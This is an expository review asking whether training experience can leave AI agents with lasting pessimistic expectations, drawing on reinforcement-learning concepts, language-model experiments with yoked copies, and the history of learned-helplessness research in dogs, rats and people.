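# Can training experience give AI agents lasting pessimistic expectations?

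## What a generalized pessimistic expectation is and how to recognise one

An agent has a generalized pessimistic expectation when it comes to expect in one setting that acting or cooperating will bring no benefit, and then applies that expectation in new settings where it is false. The idea comes from animal psychology. In 1967, researchers found that most dogs given electric shocks they could not stop later failed to escape shocks they could have stopped. Such results have since been called "learned helplessness". Some AI researchers now look for a counterpart in artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions and receive outcomes. Some of these agents learn only by trial and error, while others are language models, which learn from text and may then be trained further with rewards.

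Suppose a researcher trains an agent in a room with one button. Each press brings a small penalty and never helps, and after a while the agent stops pressing. The researcher then moves it to a second room with a different button, where a press brings a reward several times larger than the penalty, but the agent stays passive.

An agent that rarely presses a button that gives a reward may expect failure, judging the chance of success too low to make pressing worthwhile. It may instead have a habit of not pressing buttons, regardless of what it predicts would happen. Or its training may have reduced its ability to learn, so that it occasionally presses and collects the reward but hardly changes as a result.

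An expectation of failure should change with evidence. If the agent starts pressing the new button as soon as it sees another agent press it and collect the reward, a wrong forecast was holding it back. A habit of not pressing would continue after the demonstration. Psychologists test for habits by making an outcome worthless after training and checking whether the subject keeps working for it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes using this procedure on machines. To test for a habit of inaction, the researcher instead makes pressing clearly worthwhile, confirms that the agent now predicts success, and checks whether it still does nothing. Reduced learning ability should show up as slow progress on an unrelated task that the researcher teaches by supplying the right answers.

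All three can occur together, and they have been hard to distinguish in animals. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, reported that animals with a history of uncontrollable shock started fewer responses and often had trouble learning that a response had worked when it did. Some rats occasionally ran across the test box during shock but still showed no learning curve. Maier and Seligman attributed both deficits to one learned belief, that outcomes do not depend on responses.

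"Expectation" here has a functional meaning. An agent expects failure if something inside it, or some regularity in its choices, functions as a forecast of failure would. This definition leaves open whether the agent feels discouraged, or feels anything at all.

### Control, reward and partners

Maier and Seligman defined control by comparing two probabilities: that of an outcome O when the subject makes a response R, and that of the same outcome when it does not. The response controls the outcome if and only if

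p(O | R) ≠ p(O | not R).

An outcome is uncontrollable when no response the subject makes changes its probability. If food follows 50 per cent of an animal's presses and arrives 20 per cent of the time without a press, the animal has some control over the food. It would have none by pressing if food also arrived 50 per cent of the time without a press.

Under this definition, an uncontrollable outcome can be good, as when an animal receives food every minute whatever it does. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* (2021) defines control more demandingly, as the extent to which the available actions lead quickly, reliably and efficiently to desired outcomes, and notes that perceived control can differ from actual control. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has no standard equivalent. In *Psychiatry* (2008), Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan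 tried the simplest translation, that an agent has control when repeating an action repeats its outcome, and listed its flaws. An agent whose every action reliably leads to the same outcome meets this definition but controls nothing. A rat that could reliably bring about anything except the end of the shock would also meet it, but would have no meaningful control.

A low-control expectation is the expectation that outcomes, good or bad, will not depend on one's actions. A low-reward expectation is the expectation that outcomes will be poor, whether or not they depend on one's actions. Either is a good reason to do nothing, and Huys and colleagues warn that experimenters must take great care to separate them. Published labels do not always make the distinction clear. *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026), a simulation study, applies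 "learned helplessness" to agents that stay inactive because they predict that every available action will turn out worse than they can risk. Such an agent has a low-reward expectation, but it may be quite certain that its actions have effects.

An agent can also have pessimistic expectations about its partners. Suppose two players each earn 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (choose their own gain over the joint gain). If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Against a partner that always defects, the agent does best to defect, since it earns 1 instead of 0. If it then meets a partner that cooperates first and afterwards copies the agent's last move, steady cooperation would earn it 3 a round. An agent that keeps defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. The partner's later defections copy the agent's own, but they still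 match what the agent expected.

### Priors, transfer and persistence

A prior is what an agent assumes about a new situation before it has evidence from it. Priors matter especially for decisions to act. Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* that a decision-maker learns what an active choice leads to only by making it, and will make it only if the prior is optimistic enough.

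A simple calculation shows how strong the trap can be. Suppose each press carries a penalty of 0.2 and each success brings a reward of 1, so that pressing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds 20 per cent. The agent begins in the first room as if it had already seen one success and one failure, so it estimates the chance of success at one half. After 50 failures, its estimate drops to 1 in 52, about 2 per cent. If it carries this estimate into the second room, where every press works, it never presses and so never discovers that pressing works there. If a researcher forces it to press, it needs twelve successes in a row before its estimate passes 20 per cent and it starts pressing on its own. The agent still updates perfectly well, but it recovers slowly because it started out very confident that pressing would fail. An observer who saw only the slow recovery might wrongly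 conclude that the agent had lost some of its ability to learn.

Transfer is any effect of earlier experience on behaviour or learning in a different task. Persistence is how long that effect lasts as the agent encounters evidence against its expectation. Transfer can occur with little persistence. For example, an agent might hesitate for the first three trials in a new room and then behave normally. A pessimistic prior can also be reasonable. If most buttons in a building don't work, an agent is right to expect that the next one won't either. Researchers therefore need a test room where the expectation is wrong and they can measure how much it harms the agent's performance.

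### Where training leaves its mark

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, describes an agent as something that follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state of its environment. The environment answers each action with a reward, a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as large a total as it can. Many agents also keep value estimates, written Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent corrects its estimate after each step:

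Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is an action available in that state, γ discounts later rewards, and η sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the agent had predicted.

In the first room, with a single decision per visit, Q(press) sinks towards −0.2, the penalty for pressing, while Q(wait) stays at zero. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate will never press again. Designers therefore usually make agents try random actions some of the time. If the agent picks at random on one step in ten, it presses about once every twenty steps. If its estimate carries over unchanged to the second room, where a press nets 0.8, and η is 0.1, three presses lift Q(press) above zero, and the passivity ends after about sixty steps.

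Whether the estimate carries over to a new room depends on how the agent stores it. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for each room has learned nothing about a new one. A neural network computes its estimates for both rooms from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so training in one room can change its estimates for the other. Policy-based methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and the simplest ones store no value estimate. An agent trained this way can become passive without storing a forecast that a researcher could read out, so only behavioural tests can distinguish expectation from habit.

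Language models add a second place where a history can be stored. Schulz and Scheuber explain that a model's reply depends on its weights, its context (the text in front of it, including the prompt), and a random draw among the options these leave open. Further training changes the weights, whereas a prompt that recounts twenty failed attempts may change every answer in that conversation without changing the weights.

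Starting a new conversation with nothing carried over distinguishes a lasting state from an in-context one. Only a lasting state survives, because it is in the model's weights rather than in the text of the conversation. Some agents write themselves a memory file and read it at the start of every session, which can make an in-context state look lasting. For these agents, the test requires deleting the file first.

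### Yoked partners and the unexposed group

Bad outcomes may affect a subject whether or not it can control them. To isolate the effect of control, psychologists use a yoked design, in which two subjects receive the same outcomes at the same times but only one can control them. When that subject ends a shock, its partner's shock ends too. Any later difference between the two should therefore come from whether they had control.

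Comparing subjects who had control with their yoked partners, who did not, cannot show which group changed. Suppose the subjects with control learn a new task in 10 trials and their partners take 20. If unexposed subjects, who had neither experience, also take 10, lack of control slowed learning. If they take 20, lack of control had no effect and having control sped up learning. A pessimistic expectation would make the partners slower than unexposed subjects, so a study without an unexposed group cannot provide evidence for one, however large the gap between the other two groups.

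The yoked design has a known weakness in animals. The psychologist Russell Church argued in 1964 that because each outcome follows the behaviour of the subject with control, the series of outcomes will suit that subject better than its partner, and that testing more pairs does not remove this bias. Maier and Seligman replied that the objection does not apply to helplessness experiments, because the yoked group is the one under study and the other groups are its controls. The dispute matters much less for AI agents, because a researcher can copy a model exactly. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) gave pairs of identical language-model copies a two-turn text game in which they answered A or B. One copy's rewards depended on its own answers, and the other copy received the same rewards whatever it answered.

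In the game's main version, answering B on the first turn also reduced the reward by 0.2, to represent the effort of pressing a panel. The yoked copy could therefore correctly learn that answering B lowered its reward and brought nothing extra. Because passivity is the correct response during training, it isn't evidence of an unwarranted expectation. Only behaviour in a later task, where acting increases the reward, can reveal one. For the unexposed group, Schulz used reference copies that did the same practice on a second game as every other copy, but did no learning from reward.

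### What a positive answer requires

To show that an agent has a lasting pessimistic expectation, a researcher needs an identical copy that missed the experience, and a new task in which the expectation is false and the old responses don't directly help. The test must follow a fresh start, with any earlier conversation cleared. If the test measures learning speed, the researcher has to reset more than the conversation. Schulz also reset the running statistics that the training procedure keeps between steps, and brought the weights to a common scale, because scale alone can change how fast a network trains. A language model may also be imitating written accounts of people who give up, which researchers can probe by giving an untrained "told copy" the same history as text.

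The hardest requirement is measuring the expectation itself, because a low score in the new room is compatible with all three explanations of passivity. Schulz measured plasticity, the speed at which a trained model learns from further training, by how much each copy improved from its own starting point. On some targets, the copies that started behind learned faster, so initial performance would have been a poor guide to plasticity. But plasticity doesn't measure expectation either, since a copy may learn slowly without expecting anything bad.

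Choices can come closer to revealing an expectation. Granwald and colleagues had 279 people choose repeatedly between a certain bad outcome and a costly attempt to avoid it. People could fight a robber for their tips in one task and try to repair a failing factory machine in the other. The researchers used these choices to infer each person's prior about whether trying would work, and a single prior shared across both tasks fitted the behaviour best. A researcher could test agents in a similar way by varying the penalty for pressing before the agent has any evidence from the new room. An agent with only a habit of not pressing would refuse whatever the penalty. If a success earns a reward of 1, and the agent presses when the penalty is 0.1 but refuses when it is 0.3, it acts as though the chance of success is between 10 and 30 per cent.

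Few studies come near this standard. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce a comparable state in one. Only 11 compared the machine with an identical copy, established what kind of change had occurred and recorded whether it lasted. Another 25 did part of this, and most of those recorded only a questionnaire score or an output. Two language models coded the studies and no human coder checked their work, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

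### Pessimism by design

Engineers also use "pessimism" for something they build into agents on purpose. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out, so it may overestimate an action that appears in the records only three times, with lucky results. The usual remedy, which *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls "pessimism in the face of uncertainty", is to rank actions by estimated reward minus a margin for uncertainty. An action with an estimated success rate of 0.9 and a margin of 0.4 then ranks below one with a rate of 0.7 and a margin of 0.02. Agents that can explore often do the reverse and add a bonus for actions they have seldom tried. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the difference to coverage, meaning how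 well the data represent the situations that matter, because an exploring agent can improve its coverage while an offline agent has to guard against gaps in the data it is given.

Caution that designers build into an agent can persist after it stops being useful. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline method, lowers the value estimates of actions that the new policy favours more than the records support. Murphy notes that when such an agent moves on to live training, it can waste time at the start "fixing the pessimism", and that a later variant, calibrated Q-learning, limits how far the estimates may fall. From the outside, the agent might look much like the one that ignored a working button, but its low estimates have a different origin. They come from a penalty that the designers chose and apply to actions for which the records offer little support, whereas the agent in the first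 room had pressed its button many times and correctly learned that it did nothing.

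## Animal experiments with uncontrollable shock

Research on helplessness began in the mid-1960s, when Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, were testing a theory of how animals learn to avoid danger. They planned to teach dogs to fear a signal by pairing it with shock, and then to teach them to avoid shock in a different apparatus. Many of the dogs never learned the second task. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz report in *From Helplessness to Hope* that Leaf and Overmier avoided the problem by reversing the two stages. Two fellow students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, thought the dogs' failure was worth studying in itself.

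### The dog experiments of 1967

Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, used two very different pieces of apparatus. In the first, a dog hung in a cloth hammock with its legs through four holes, while electrodes on its hind feet delivered shocks that it could neither prevent nor end. About 24 hours later, the dog went into a shuttle box with two compartments separated by a barrier as high as its shoulder. On each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. Jumping the barrier within those ten seconds prevented the shock, and jumping later ended it. If the dog didn't jump, the shock lasted 50 seconds before the trial stopped. Each dog had ten trials, and each group had eight dogs.

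| Shocks in the hammock | Dogs that never escaped (of 8) | Failures to escape (of 80 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 |
| 64 shocks of 5 seconds | 5 | 68 |
| 640 shocks of half a second | 4 | 55 |
| 64 shocks of half a second | 3 | 42 |

Even the dogs that received only 32 seconds of shock in total took longer to jump than the unshocked dogs, but the number of times they failed did not differ reliably from any other group's.

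A dog that had not been shocked before typically barked, ran and jumped until it got over the barrier, and then escaped faster on later trials. A dog that had been shocked in the hammock began in much the same way, but soon fell silent and stayed where it was until the shock stopped. Even if it escaped once, it often failed to escape on the next trial. These dogs were physically able to jump the barrier, and some crossed it between trials or jumped it to get out at the end of the session.

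No dog in this experiment could end the hammock shocks, so the results could not separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of shock itself. *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) compared dogs that had control with dogs that did not. Eight dogs could end each of 64 hammock shocks by pressing a panel with the head. Eight yoked dogs received the same amount of shock, but their panels did nothing, and they typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. Another eight dogs had no hammock session. In the shuttle box, the dogs that had controlled the shocks failed on an average of 2.63 trials out of ten, the unshocked dogs on 2.25 and the yoked dogs on 7.25. Six yoked dogs failed on at least nine trials, compared with one unshocked dog and none of the dogs that had controlled the shocks.

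In their 1976 review, Maier and Seligman report that about 150 dogs received inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969. About two thirds later failed to learn to escape shock, while the rest seemed completely normal, and none fell in between. About 5 per cent of dogs without any earlier shock also failed to learn. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explained these differences.

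### Church's objection to yoking

Seligman and Maier set the length of each yoked dog's shock to the average on the same trial among the dogs that could control it, rather than pairing dogs one to one. This gave the two groups equal amounts of shock, but it did not resolve Russell Church's objection that a series of outcomes suits the subject that produced it better than the subject that receives it.

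Yoked dogs can fare worse than dogs with control even if control itself has no effect. Suppose half of all dogs feel shock three times as strongly as the others, and that with a working panel these sensitive dogs end it after one second while the others take three. If distress is strength multiplied by duration, every dog with control suffers 3 units. The yoked dogs all receive the average duration, two seconds, so the sensitive ones suffer 6 units and the others 2, for an average of 4. A larger sample would not remove this gap. Maier and Seligman reply that the yoked group is the one under study and the others are its controls, but that does not remove the gap either. Comparing yoked dogs with unshocked dogs avoids the bias, but it shows the effect of shock, not of lacking control.

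Seligman and Maier also discarded two dogs from the group with control because they had failed to end 18 of the last 20 shocks. A dog that is slow to learn one escape response might be slow to learn another, and there was no way to remove the equivalent dogs from the yoked group. One of the discarded dogs later escaped normally in the shuttle box, but that test came 48 hours after the shocks, when Overmier and Seligman's dogs had recovered anyway. Still, if both dogs had stayed in and failed, two of the ten dogs with control would have failed, compared with six of the eight yoked dogs, so discarding them cannot explain the result. The bias Church described is harder to rule out from the dog data alone, and better evidence came decades later from rats.

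### The learned-expectation account

Seligman and Maier explained the yoked dogs' passivity as the result of learning. At first, shock makes every dog active. A yoked dog then learns that the shock is equally likely to end whether or not it acts. Animals act partly because they expect action to bring relief, so the dog now has less reason to try. When it is shocked again in the shuttle box, it still expects its actions to make no difference.

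Maier and Seligman developed this into a general theory in 1976, in which information about the world produces an expectation, and the expectation produces behaviour. The expectation is the essential step, because an animal could experience uncontrollable shock without forming it, and a person could form it just from being told that nothing will work. Later researchers have described the expectation as a Bayesian prior about how much control a new situation offers.

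The theory explained three kinds of deficit, including a motivational one, in which the animal makes fewer attempts to escape, and a cognitive one, in which it has trouble learning from success. An ordinary dog that sits through three or four shocks and then happens to jump the barrier will jump reliably from then on. About a third of the dogs with a history of inescapable shock also made one successful jump after a few trials, but then went back to taking the shock. Maier and Seligman's explanation was that such a dog had already seen many shocks end by coincidence just as it did something, so one successful jump looked like another coincidence. In the hammock, for example, one shock might have ended just as the dog turned its head, while the next continued when it turned its head and the one after that ended when it did not.

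Explaining the emotional deficit required the further assumption that an animal stays afraid until it learns whether it can control the threat. Its fear then fades if it has control and gives way to depression if it does not. Early evidence was mixed. In a 1958 experiment, four "executive" monkeys that could prevent shocks by pressing a bar developed stomach ulcers and died, while their four yoked partners did not. But the experimenters had chosen the first four monkeys to start pressing as the executives, and so may have selected the most excitable ones. When Jay Weiss repeated the experiment with randomly assigned rats, the yoked rats had more and worse ulcers and lost more weight than those that could control the shocks.

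The theory's first two parts do not depend on pain. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall in *From helplessness to controllability* that Maier and Seligman did not at first think it important that shock is stressful, and predicted that food delivered regardless of behaviour would also interfere with later learning to obtain food.

### Rival explanations and their tests

The simplest alternative explanation was that the dogs had got used to shock and no longer minded it. But when Overmier and Seligman raised the shuttle-box current from 4.5 to 6.5 milliamperes, eight dogs that had previously received inescapable shock still failed on 54 of 80 trials. The dogs that could end their hammock shocks should also have become equally used to shock, yet they escaped normally.

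A more serious rival explanation was learned inactivity. A dog in the hammock may have learned that holding still, or tensing in a certain way, made the shock hurt less, and kept doing so in the shuttle box. It would then have a habit of inaction but no particular expectation about its prospects. Overmier and Seligman tested this by paralysing dogs with curare, a muscle-blocking drug, so that no movement could bring relief. Dogs shocked while paralysed failed to escape on 47 of 80 trials the next day, compared with 13 for dogs that were paralysed but not shocked. Bracewell and Black objected that the brain signals for movement might still have been rewarded by accident.

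In 1970 Maier took the opposite approach and deliberately trained dogs to keep still. One group could end each shock only by keeping the head almost motionless between panels about six millimetres away. A yoked group received the same shocks but could not end them. If a habit of inactivity caused dogs to fail in the shuttle box, the dogs trained to keep still should have done at least as badly there as the yoked dogs. They were slow to start jumping, so the habit did carry over, but all of them eventually learned, while half of the yoked dogs never learned in twelve days of testing. Inescapable shock might still train an even stronger habit, but no one had shown what that habit was.

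Experiments with rats gave mixed results. In *Effects of inescapable shock in the rat*, Burdette, Krantz and Amsel used trials in a straight alley to teach shocked rats to approach when afraid. This reduced the later deficit, as a theory of competing responses predicts, but the behaviour of a control group led the researchers to consider other explanations.

Weiss and his colleagues proposed a chemical cause. Inescapable shock lowers the brain's supply of norepinephrine, a signalling chemical involved in movement, so the animals might have been unable to move enough to escape. Rats that swam for a few minutes in water at 2 °C, which also depletes norepinephrine, were later very poor at learning to escape shock, while rats that swam at 28 °C learned normally. The effect of the cold swim was gone after 48 hours. The result hardest to reconcile with the learning theory was that 14 sessions of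 inescapable shock removed the deficit, whereas a learned expectation should have grown stronger. The deficit presumably disappeared because the chemical response had worn off.

Maier and Testa separated problems with movement from problems with learning by changing how obvious it was that crossing a shuttle box ended the shock. Rats cross readily when shocked, so earlier shock does not affect them if a single crossing ends the shock. When they have to cross and come back, many rats previously given inescapable shock fail. Maier and Testa interrupted the shock for one second after the first crossing, which left the effort the same but gave an early sign of progress, and the deficit disappeared. Then they required only one crossing but delayed the end of the shock by a second or more, and the deficit returned, so lack of strength can't explain the results.

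Maier and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Minor, Jackson and Maier in which rats had to withhold a movement to escape. Rats with a history of uncontrollable shock were too active and failed to escape because they kept making the movement. Work by Lee and Maier suggested that such rats attend less to their own actions and more to cues around them. These rats learned better than normal rats when a task depended on outside cues, which counts against a general loss of learning ability. The result also fits the learned-expectation account only loosely, because a rat that looks beyond its own actions for the causes of events need not expect things to go badly.

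### Which new tasks were affected

The effect appeared whether dogs were first shocked in the hammock or in the shuttle box. Dogs shocked in the shuttle box later failed to press panels in the hammock. Dogs also failed to act on a warning signal when acting early was the only way to prevent a shock. But both places involved shock, so the dogs might have learned only that this kind of pain cannot be stopped.

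Maier and Seligman's review describes experiments that changed the second task more drastically. In one, mice that had received inescapable shocks were the slowest to swim out of a flooded alley. In another, Rosellini and Seligman trained rats to run to a box for food, stopped supplying the food, and gave the rats a chance to jump out of the empty box. Rats that had earlier been unable to end shocks tended to stay. The earlier shocks impaired their escape from an unpleasant situation but not their pursuit of food, since they had learned to run for it as quickly as the other rats and kept running for as long after it stopped.

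Inescapable shock also changed social behaviour. Rats that had received it fought less when later shocked in pairs. In an unpublished study, dogs that had received it as puppies lost to other dogs when competing for a cup of food with room for only one nose.

A few experiments used no shock, and these provide the best evidence on whether lack of control is enough by itself to impair later learning. Pigeons that received food whatever they did were later slower to begin pecking a lit key than pigeons that had earned their food by pressing a treadle. Critics objected that the birds might have learned to stand by the food hopper, and that pecking in that procedure depends little on its consequences. Welker then swapped the tasks, so that birds trained on a key or given free food had to press a treadle. The birds given free food were again slower to learn, and the difference grew when each portion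 took three presses. Bainbridge gave 50-day-old rats a problem with no solution. Twenty days later, they did very poorly on new problems that could be solved, including a maze.

Something similar may happen in primates. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019) cites studies in which young primates that controlled the delivery of rewards later coped more actively with stress, while those that received rewards regardless of their behaviour were more anxious and explored less in new situations. The latter had no reason to expect bad outcomes, so if they carried an expectation into the new situations, it was that they would have little control rather than that they would get few rewards.

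### How long the effect lasted

Overmier and Seligman gave dogs one session of uncontrollable shock in a hammock, then varied the time before testing them in a shuttle box. The effect of the session was gone in two days. After 24 hours, four of eight dogs never escaped. After 48, 72 or 144 hours, only one dog in each group of eight never escaped, the same number as among dogs with no earlier shock.

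But five of the six passive dogs in Seligman and Maier's experiment still failed every trial a week later. Unlike the dogs that recovered, they had already been tested in the shuttle box at 24 hours and failed. Seligman and Maier thought the shocks might have caused a temporary emotional state that became associated with the box. A lack of evidence would have the same result, since a dog that does not jump never learns that jumping stops the shock.

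Repeated exposure also made the effect last. Seligman and Groves found that dogs given four sessions of inescapable shock still failed to escape shock a week later. Dogs raised in laboratory cages, with little experience of controlling anything, needed only two sessions. The findings in rats conflict, perhaps because the procedures differed. Maier and Seligman report failures a week after a single session, whereas Baratta and colleagues report that the effect lasts two to three days.

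The effects of early experience could last much longer. Hannum, Rosellini and Seligman gave rats four sessions of shock shortly after weaning, then tested them at 90 days of age on a task that required three lever presses to end a shock. Rats that had received inescapable shocks failed, while those that had received escapable shocks or none did well.

The effect can also persist through successful training, even when it doesn't show up on an ordinary test. In a 1974 study by Testa, Juraska and Maier, *Prior exposure to inescapable electric shock in rats affects extinction behavior*, rats with a history of inescapable shock learned to cross the shuttle box as well as other rats. When the experimenters then made the shock inescapable again, these rats responded less often and more slowly than the others.

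*Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) reports that chronically passive dogs did not recover with time, but did recover after being repeatedly forced to make the response that ended the shock. The experimenter removed the barrier and pulled each dog across the box on a long leash. Three dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 crossings before they began to move on their own, whereas an ordinary dog needs about one success. After that, they escaped reliably even with the barrier back in place. This pattern fits a strong but mistaken expectation that gave way to repeated evidence, though the leash also gave the dogs practice in the movement itself.

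### Protection by earlier control

Seligman and Maier reasoned that a dog that had already learned to end shocks would be slower to conclude that it couldn't. They gave nine dogs ten escape trials in the shuttle box, then 64 inescapable shocks in the hammock the next day, and returned them to the shuttle box on the third day. Apart from a brief setback, these dogs performed like dogs that had never had inescapable shock. Nine dogs without the first session did much worse and stayed worse over 40 trials. Another nine had a first session in which jumping did not end the shock, and that session did not protect them.

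Having once had control, the protected dogs also pressed the useless panels in the hammock more than the others did. Psychologists call this protective effect "immunisation".

These dogs had already practised the response that Seligman and Maier later tested, so they might have kept a strong habit of jumping. To rule this out, Maier and Rhoades trained rats to end shocks by turning a small wheel, gave them inescapable shock in a tube, and then tested them in a shuttle box. The wheel training still partly protected the rats, even though turning a wheel is not practice for running.

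Later work found that the protection can last a long time and extend to other kinds of stress. Baratta and colleagues report that rats which controlled shocks at 35 days of age did not show the usual effects of inescapable shock when they received it 56 days later. Rats that had controlled shocks a week earlier also coped better with defeat by another rat, even though the two experiences took place on different floors of the building with different experimenters. Under similar laboratory conditions, the effects of a single experience of control lasted weeks longer than those of a single experience of helplessness.

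### The default-passivity account

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation, arguing that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock and that animals instead learn that they have control. Baratta and colleagues describe the biology behind this view.

Shock excites the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells, many of which release the signalling chemical serotonin. The serotonin reaches regions that produce fear and others that organise escape, strengthening fear and suppressing escape. The signals that excite the raphe during shock are equally strong whether or not the animal can control the shock. If it can, however, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects that the animal's actions end the shock and activates raphe cells that inhibit the serotonin cells. Without control, this inhibition doesn't occur, and the serotonin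 cells become oversensitive. For a few days afterwards, even five minutes with a young rat triggers a large release of serotonin.

Several experiments support the raphe's role. Destroying the nucleus prevents the effects of inescapable shock, and so does blocking its serotonin cells, either during the shocks or during the later test. Stimulating these cells with drugs makes a rat that has received no inescapable shock behave as though it had. The oversensitivity depends on a receptor that normally limits serotonin release. This receptor takes a few days to recover, which would explain why passivity fades over a similar period.

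The account also explains why control protects against some effects of shock but not others. Stress hormones rise equally in rats with and without control, and both groups lose interest in sugar water. Baratta et al. (2007) found that earlier shocks increased rats' fear of ferret odour by the same amount whether or not the rats could end the shocks.

### Silencing the prefrontal cortex

In the key experiment, published in 2005, José Amat and colleagues let rats control shock while preventing their prefrontal cortex from responding to it. A rat sat in a small box with electrodes on its tail and a wheel in front of it. Turning the wheel ended the shock both for that rat and for a yoked partner whose wheel could not turn. *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006) used the same method and describes it in detail. The rats received 100 shocks, about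 a minute apart. A quarter-turn was enough to end the shock at first, and the requirement rose to as many as four full turns as a rat improved. If the rat did not turn the wheel far enough within 30 seconds, the shock stopped anyway. Before the session, some rats received muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences brain cells, in the medial prefrontal cortex, and the others received salt water.

The rats whose prefrontal cortex was silenced with muscimol learned to turn the wheel and ended their shocks as efficiently as rats with a working prefrontal cortex. But successfully ending the shock a hundred times did not protect them. Their serotonin cells responded as strongly as those of the yoked rats, and in a later shuttle-box test, after the drug had worn off, they escaped as poorly as the yoked rats. Muscimol made no difference to yoked or unshocked rats, so the drug did not cause passivity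 by itself.

The team then did the reverse, activating the prefrontal cortex with a drug while rats received shocks they could not end. These rats later escaped well, and their serotonin cells had responded only weakly. Activating the cortex without shock gave no protection against later shocks, so the protective change required activation and shock at the same time.

Together the two manipulations also answer Church's objection, because a mismatch between the animal and its series of shocks cannot explain either result. In the first, rats that could end the shocks by acting still became passive. In the second, yoked rats were protected even though another rat's behaviour determined the timing of their shocks.

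Immunisation also depends on the prefrontal cortex. Amat and colleagues gave male rats control over shock, then inescapable shock in a different apparatus seven days later, and a shuttle-box test the next day. Silencing the prefrontal cortex during either shock session abolished the protection. Cells need to make new proteins for lasting changes, and a drug that stops them doing so abolished the protection when given around the first session but had no effect when given before the second. The rats therefore seem to store the experience of control in the prefrontal cortex and to need that region again for the experience to protect them during later shock.

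Baratta and colleagues report that control does not protect female rats as it does males, although females learn to turn the wheel equally well. During the task, females mainly use a brain circuit for habits, which repeats an action without tracking what it achieves, while males use a circuit that does track it. A drug that shifted females to the second circuit gave them the protection too. An experience of control may therefore have no general lasting effect if the animal has learned the action only as a habit. *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions* (Sajid, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos, 2026) reports that this region registers actions in mice, but that mice could still carry out avoidance under threat without its normal activity.

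### Objections to the revision

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021), a commentary in a Chinese psychology journal, disputes the new account. It argues that helplessness comes from losing an expectation of control, and that laboratory rats have probably never had that expectation, so experiments on them would miss the phenomenon. It also objects that nobody has shown that the prefrontal cortex receives equal input during escapable and inescapable shock, so the cortex's weaker response without control might have some other cause. It proposes experiments in which animals have a long period of control, then a long period without it.

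Earlier results make the argument about laboratory rats hard to accept. The cage-raised dogs had the least chance to form an expectation of control, and they became helpless most easily. Immunisation protected animals that first had control and then lost it. A much longer period of uncontrollable shock might still overturn that protection, which the proposed design could test. The drug that activated the prefrontal cortex in yoked rats changed their later behaviour whatever input the region was receiving. This supports the region's causal role but does not show how it detects control.

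Some of the older findings are a better reason to doubt the revision. A receptor that recovers in a few days can't by itself explain why dogs still fail to escape shock a week after four sessions, or why rats shocked at weaning fail at 90 days. A surge of serotonin during shock also doesn't obviously explain why pigeons given free food are slow to learn to work for it. Animals may well have an unlearned passive response to prolonged shock and also be able to learn that their actions have no effect. Not all psychologists have adopted the revision. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, still say that helplessness can result from learning, and suggest that control might be learned in a similar way.

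### Learners without a stress response

An artificial agent has no raphe nucleus, so the two accounts lead to different predictions about it. The learned-expectation account requires only a learner that registers whether its actions make a difference and applies what it has learned to new situations. Such an agent should become passive after uncontrollable outcomes, whether penalties or rewards, and more so with longer training. The passivity should not fade with time alone, because the agent has no receptors that need to recover. It should last until the agent gets evidence that its actions make a difference, and earlier experience of control should make it less likely to develop.

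The default-passivity account predicts that uncontrollable penalties will not make an agent without stress physiology passive, because such an agent lacks the brainstem response that causes passivity. The agent could still learn from having control. In that case, the copy that had control should do better on a later task than both its yoked partner and an unexposed copy, which should perform alike. The learned-expectation account instead predicts that the yoked copy will do worse than the unexposed one.

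Rats with intact stress physiology sometimes show the first of these patterns too. Baratta and colleagues had rats compete for a single warm spot on a cold cage floor a week after shock. Rats that had controlled their shocks held the spot longer than yoked or unshocked rats, which did not differ from each other. Without the unshocked rats for comparison, the yoked rats would have appeared helpless.

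## Experiments with people: loss of control and scarcity of reward

In the early 1970s psychologists began looking for helplessness in people, using loud noise and unsolvable puzzles instead of painful shocks. The experiments showed that uncontrollable events could impair people's later performance, sometimes on quite different tasks. They also started a dispute about the cause of the impairment, because people who lose control of a task usually lose rewards as well.

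### The first demonstrations

In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) tested 96 students. One group heard 30 bursts of a loud tone and could end each burst by pressing a button. A second group had a button that did nothing, and a third skipped this stage. All the students then sat at a different table, where they could end the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side of a box. The correct side alternated from trial to trial. Students with the useless button failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13 per cent for students with the working button and 11 per cent for those who had skipped the first stage. Since the last two groups performed about equally well, the difference came from harm done by the useless button rather than any advantage from the working one.

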